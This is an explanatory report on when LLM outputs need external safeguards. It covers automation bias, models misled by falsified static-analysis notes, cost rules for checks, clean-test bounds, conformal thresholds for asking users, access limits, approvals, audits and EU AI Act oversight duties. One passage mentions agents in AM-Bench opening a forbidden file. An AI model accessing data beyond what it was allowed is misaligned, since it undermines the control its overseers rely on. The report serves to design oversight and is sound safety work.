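A person can catch errors that no rule or document covers. If the assistant books a call for 3 pm in the wrong time zone, the user can spot the mistake immediately because they know where they are. But the person has to examine the part that might be wrong. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed Mata's filing, read it for style and checked none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

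People who do examine the output may still defer to it. This is called automation bias, and it can affect specialists in their own field. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

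| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong advice at most about 80% of the time, and very experienced ones at most about 55%. The true rates may be lower because some of the wrong ratings in the last column may have been the radiologists' own mistakes. The difference between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline, so wrong advice can be worse than no advice.

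The mammogram suggestions came from a simulated system, not an LLM, and the radiologists saw far more wrong suggestions than a good product would give. People might defer more to LLMs because they write fluent, confident explanations, or less if the explanations help people spot mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the first possibility plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

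People can also underuse a model that is right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, even though GPT-4 performed well alone. The doctors presumably ignored or overruled some good answers, so a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them.

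A check is independent if a mistake by the model doesn't make the check more likely to fail. A radiologist who reads a mammogram before seeing the model's suggestion comes closer to this than one who sees the suggestion first. A simple rule can sometimes do better than a human reviewer. Yin wrote one that flagged diagnoses made without enough laboratory data. On a small set of fictional cases, it caught all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that the human reviewer had marked as correct. Yin had adjusted the rule on these cases, so it may perform worse on new ones.

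### When the tool is wrong

Models can defer to their tools much as people defer to models. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this with static analysis, in which a program looks for faults in code without running it. They asked models whether C and C++ functions contained a security vulnerability, using a vulnerable and a repaired version of each function. They also gave the models notes about the code, including some they had falsified.

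A false assurance was a note that the vulnerable version of a function had a safety check it actually lacked. One such note stated that line 12 made sure a number wasn't negative, but line 12 only ended the function. A false alarm was a note that the repaired version still lacked a check. The models had the whole function in the prompt and could have found either mistake by reading it.

The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant code, and 64% when given false assurances about the same code. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it.

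Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection for four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations in the study. One explanation is that an alarm gives a model something to look for, while an assurance suggests it can stop looking. The models' answers fit this explanation. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

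When given the claims and the code in a separate prompt, the same model refuted 76% of the false assurances, close to the 79% for false alarms. It was much less reliable on true warnings, wrongly refuting 45% of them.

Instructions to be careful worked less well. Rewriting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points in the first test but by only 7 on new functions, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Asking the model to decide before it saw the notes, which can reduce over-reliance in people, gained 5 points on a development set. Checking the claims in a separate prompt and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted gained 13.

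Liu and Gao chose this last method for a final test on 300 new pairs of functions. Deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy didn't fall when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

Static-analysis products may word their findings differently from these invented notes and make subtler mistakes. Showing models all the correct notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. For this task, a developer who adds an analyser's guarantees to the prompt may gain little accuracy when the guarantees are right and lose much more when they are wrong.

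## When an external safeguard becomes necessary

Checks take time and money, and some make a system worse, as the false assurances did in Liu and Gao's tests, so a developer has to decide which checks are worth having. The developer must separately decide whether the system would be acceptable without an external safeguard, because a check can be well worth having and still leave the system too dangerous to use.

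### What a check is worth

A check is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of running it plus the cost of the right answers it rejects. For an average output, this means

p(1 − f)H > K + (1 − p)gR.

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, f is the check's false-acceptance rate, and g is its false-rejection rate. H is the harm from using a wrong output, K is the cost of one check, and R is the loss from rejecting a right output.

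Samani and Atkeson apply this reasoning to Blocksworld plans that GPT-4 wrote and then judged in a study by Valmeekam and colleagues. GPT-4's check stopped 7 of the 45 invalid plans and wrongly rejected 1 valid one. The table also uses invented penalties: 100 units for carrying out an invalid plan, 1 for a check and 10 for rejecting a valid plan.

| | No check | GPT-4's self-check |
|---|---|---|
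| Bad plans carried out | 45 × 100 = 4,500 | 38 × 100 = 3,800 |
| Checks | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Wrong rejections | 0 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Total cost | 4,500 | 3,910 |

The self-check prevents 700 units of harm for 110, so it is worth having. It would break even if each bad plan caused only about 16 units of harm. But 38 bad plans still pass, causing 3,800 units of harm.

The validator VAL could also stop those 38 plans. If it ran after the self-check, on the 92 plans GPT-4 accepted, it would be worth up to 41 units per plan. If it cost less than about 14 units per plan, it would be cheaper to drop the self-check and validate all 100. So the value of a check depends on which other checks are available.

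Deciding whether a model needs an external safeguard also requires accurate error rates. Samani and Atkeson recommend recording each output before any other component changes it. GPT-4 reached a success rate of 88% with help from VAL, a validator. A developer who thought GPT-4 had achieved that rate on its own might remove the validator that made it possible.

The error rates need to be measured again when the model or the prompt changes. The judge's 2023 prompt included no worked examples and allowed feedback in any form. One prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) requires the model to reason through the plan and end with one of three fixed verdicts. These differences could change the error rates considerably.

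### Four conditions

The cost rule doesn't set a limit on the harm that remains. People have to set that limit, preferably with some say for those who would suffer the harm. An external safeguard is necessary when four conditions hold together:

1. Self-detection misses too many errors of the relevant kind.
2. The harm they could do exceeds what people can accept.
3. Nobody could undo the harm in time.
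4. Nobody downstream would notice the error before it did harm.

If any of the four conditions is false, either the system already has some other protection or the error doesn't matter enough to require a safeguard. "Necessary" here means that the model should not do the task without the safeguard. If all four hold and no safeguard is good enough, the remaining option is to avoid using the model for the task.

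The words "of the relevant kind" matter in the first condition because a self-check that catches 90% of arithmetic slips may still catch none of the meetings booked in the wrong time zone. The third condition depends partly on whether anyone notices the error. Changing a calendar entry takes seconds, but someone has to spot the wrong time zone before the call.

The table applies the conditions to three invented cases.

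| Condition | Draft email | Deleting old customer records | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-detection misses too many errors | Probably, if the model has learned a fact wrong | Yes, if the request doesn't define "old" | Yes, if the patient's weight is missing and the model guesses it |
| Harm exceeds what people can accept | Rarely | Often | Yes |
| Nobody could undo it in time | No, because the user hasn't sent it | Only if there is no usable backup | Often, once the patient has taken the drug |
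| Nobody downstream would notice | Usually false, because the user reads it first | Possibly true for months | Depends on the pharmacist or nurse |

The draft email usually needs no further safeguard, because the user reads it before sending it. If the assistant sends its emails itself, the last two conditions can be met, and an email that promises a customer the wrong price may meet all four.

Whether the deletion can be undone depends mainly on the backup, which is itself an external safeguard. The agent must not be able to change or delete the backup, and it must be kept for longer than people take to notice the loss. A backup that expires after 30 days is little help if the company first looks for the missing records at the end of the quarter.

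The drug-dose example, with invented numbers, shows how good a safeguard may have to be. Suppose a model recommends 10,000 doses and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. If its self-check misses 68% of the wrong doses, as Gemma's missed 68% of its errors on trivia, 68 remain. A pharmacist who catches half of those leaves 34. If the hospital will accept at most one wrong dose, it needs another check that catches at least 33 of the 34, which means a false-acceptance rate of about 3%. The check has to achieve that rate on errors that both the model and the pharmacist missed, which are probably harder to catch than most.

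### How little a clean test proves

A developer might hope to avoid a safeguard by showing that the model almost never makes the error. This is difficult when the acceptable error rate is very low. If a system errs with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. So n clean trials show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 3/n.

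The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who haven't seen a particular complication in more than 30 operations. After 100 operations without the complication, its rate could still be as high as 3%. A developer needs about 30,000 error-free trials to bound an error rate at 1 in 10,000.

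Faulty software can easily pass its tests. Each of Knight and Leveson's programs passed 200 tests, which by the rule of three puts an upper limit of 1.5% on its failure rate. A program with their average failure rate of 0.07% would pass all 200 about 87% of the time.

The limit also applies separately to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 3,000 dose recommendations contain no errors, the overall upper limit, 3/n, is 0.1%. But if only 60 of them were for children, the upper limit for children is 5%. The true rate may be much lower in both cases.

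Trials are easy to overcount when testing a language model. Asking the same 20 questions 50 times each produces 1,000 answers, but they are closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, because a model that answers a question correctly once will often do so every time. The test also needs a reliable grader. If the model grades its own answers and misses 68% of its errors, finding no errors only limits the rate of errors it can detect. The upper limit on the total error rate then rises to 3/(0.32n), or about 9.4/n.

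The results of even a large, well-marked test can become outdated. Samani and Atkeson note that a reliability estimate holds only for the model, the machine and the kinds of input that produced it. A developer who replaces the model has to measure reliability again, unless there is good evidence that the new one is at least as reliable for the same task.

### Ways to rely less on the model

A system can rely less on a model only if it can rely more on something else. Samani and Atkeson describe six ways to do this, mostly with examples from robotics.

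| Change | Example | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A fallback controller takes over from the model | Another source for the decision |
| Influence | The model's choice counts for less against estimates of what the robot can do | Other information to combine with it |
| Invocation | A search program asks the model only when its own search stalls | A way to continue without asking |
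| Oversight | A validator checks a plan before the robot carries it out | A way to check |
| Persistence | The robot abandons a plan partway through | A way to continue without the plan |
| Latitude | A program limits how far one command can move the robot | A way to enforce the limit without the model |

Where the rules are clear, Samani and Atkeson favour an independently verified mechanism, such as a validator or a filter. A filter changes an action as the system carries it out instead of rejecting the whole plan. For example, a drug pump could have a maximum rate that no instruction from the model can exceed.

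A maximum dose for the patient's weight would stop many tenfold errors, but it would not stop a dose that is within the limit but wrong for this patient. If the weight in the record is wrong, the maximum will be wrong too. The hospital therefore needs another safeguard for the errors that no rule covers.

### A calibrated threshold for asking

No validator can determine what a user meant by an ambiguous request. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses such cases with KnowNo, a planner that asks the user when more than one action passes its threshold. In one example, a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The model proposes four actions, KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not on the list, and the model gives each option a probability.

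KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a simple version. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. For each example, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
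2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 90, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. If that score is 0.83, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.83 = 0.17.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 60% and the metal bowl 25%, both reach the 17% threshold, so the robot asks the user. If it gives the plastic bowl 92% and no other option reaches 17%, the robot acts.

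The method works because, if the new instruction comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest example score, which means the right option passes the threshold. More generally, the chance of keeping the right option is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the permitted error rate and n is the number of examples. Here it lies between 90% and 91%.

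This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but poor probabilities make the robot ask for help more often. In tests on kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time with either PaLM-2L or GPT-3.5, both from 2023 or earlier. It asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. Without help, PaLM-2L planned correctly 62% of the time.

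The 90% is an average over possible sets of examples as well as new instructions. With a single set of 99 examples, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee held for 99% of such sets. Labelling the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

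The guarantee also applies to all instructions together, including those where the robot asks. If the robot acts alone on 40 out of 100 instructions and the right option is missing for 10, all 10 failures could be among those 40. It would then be wrong in 25% of the cases nobody checked. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this version of the method tends to fall short of its target on hard groups of cases and exceed it on easy ones.

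Ren and colleagues assume that the user answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene, and that the robot can carry out its plan. The last assumption often failed in the kitchen, where KnowNo with PaLM-2L completed 76% of tasks although it chose a correct plan for 87%.

Answering questions can also take up much of the user's time. In a multi-step sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but the user had to answer at least one question in 92% of trials. Stricter targets also need far more calibration examples. A 99.99% guarantee requires at least 9,999, and with fewer, the method has to keep every option and request help every time. For rare but very serious errors, a calibrated threshold therefore has much the same problem as a clean test.

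### Limits, approval and audits

Limiting what a model can do can reduce harm without identifying any errors. A database agent might have an account that can hide records but not delete them, or that can delete at most 100 a day. The database has to enforce the limit, because an instruction in the prompt still relies on the model to follow it. Such limits can also help when a model hasn't been told a rule. An access control would have stopped the agents in AM-Bench from opening a forbidden file whether or not they knew it was forbidden.

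A developer can widen the limits on an agent's actions as it succeeds and narrow them when it fails. Samani and Atkeson add that these successes and failures can't provide evidence about actions the limits exclude. For instance, an agent that has hidden 10,000 records correctly hasn't shown that it would delete the right ones. Samani and Atkeson recommend testing excluded actions outside normal operation, for example in a validated simulation.

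Human approval suits actions where all four conditions hold and no rule covers the likely error. The approver needs information that doesn't come only from the model. If an agent asks to delete "412 inactive accounts", its summary may repeat the mistake that led it to choose those accounts. The program could instead show the approver the number of records, a random sample of them and the date of each customer's last order, all taken directly from the database.

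A system can detect errors only in outputs that someone uses or checks. If it stops checking GPT-4's plans after most prove valid, nobody may notice if later plans are worse. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend continuing to audit a random sample after good results.

The sample has to include outputs that look fine. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, Gemma's self-check accepted 167 wrong ones, and a reviewer who read only the flagged answers would miss them all. If the reviewer also checked a random tenth of the accepted answers, they would expect to find about 17 errors. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of about 170 errors among all the accepted answers.

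Even regular audits can miss rare errors. If a company audits 200 actions a week and the error rate rises to 1%, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one error that week. If the rate rises to only 0.1%, the chance is 18%. An audit after an action also can't prevent the harm that action causes, so it can't replace a validator, limit or approval where one is necessary.

### Delay and false assurance

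Some people object that these safeguards slow systems down and make people feel safer than they are. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the complaint that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying once someone is reviewing the AI's work.

The Blocksworld counts show that false assurance can outweigh the benefit of a self-check. If a user reviews every plan and misses 40% of the bad ones, 18 of the 45 bad plans get through without the self-check. With it, the user sees only 38 bad plans, but may read them less carefully because GPT-4 has approved them. If the user then misses 50%, 19 get through, so the self-check makes the result worse even before counting the extra time and computation it takes. The break-even miss rate with the self-check is about 47%.

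The risk that users become careless is a good argument against weak checks, but it is much less persuasive against a validator such as VAL, which leaves no invalid plans for a careless user to miss. Users may still become careless about errors that the validator doesn't cover, such as a goal that puts the wrong block on top. Developers should therefore test how the whole system, including its users, performs with and without the check. They could add known errors to see how many get through.

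The cost rule already includes delay in K, and most actions don't meet all four conditions. An agent can hide records without approval and wait for a person only before deleting them permanently. Samani and Atkeson cite a Sudoku experiment in which a system adjusted when to call a stronger verifier. It checked fewer proposed moves and remained almost as accurate as when it checked them all.

### What EU law requires

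The EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems partly overlap with these safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently, and their instructions must state their accuracy and the metrics used. The systems must also be as resilient to errors as possible, which may involve backups or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate.

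The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

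Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A person can know about automation bias and still defer to a wrong answer, so complying with the article may not be enough when the four conditions hold. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the abilities that overseers should have under Article 14. Some of them, such as deciding when not to use an output, would be fairly easy to test with planted errors.

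These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national bodies needed for compliance weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

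High-risk systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A dosing system in a medical device would therefore have until August 2028, if the Act classifies it as high-risk. An agent that deletes a shop's customer records probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the National Law Review's examples of stand-alone high-risk systems are all defined by their purpose. The shop may still need a backup that the agent can't reach.
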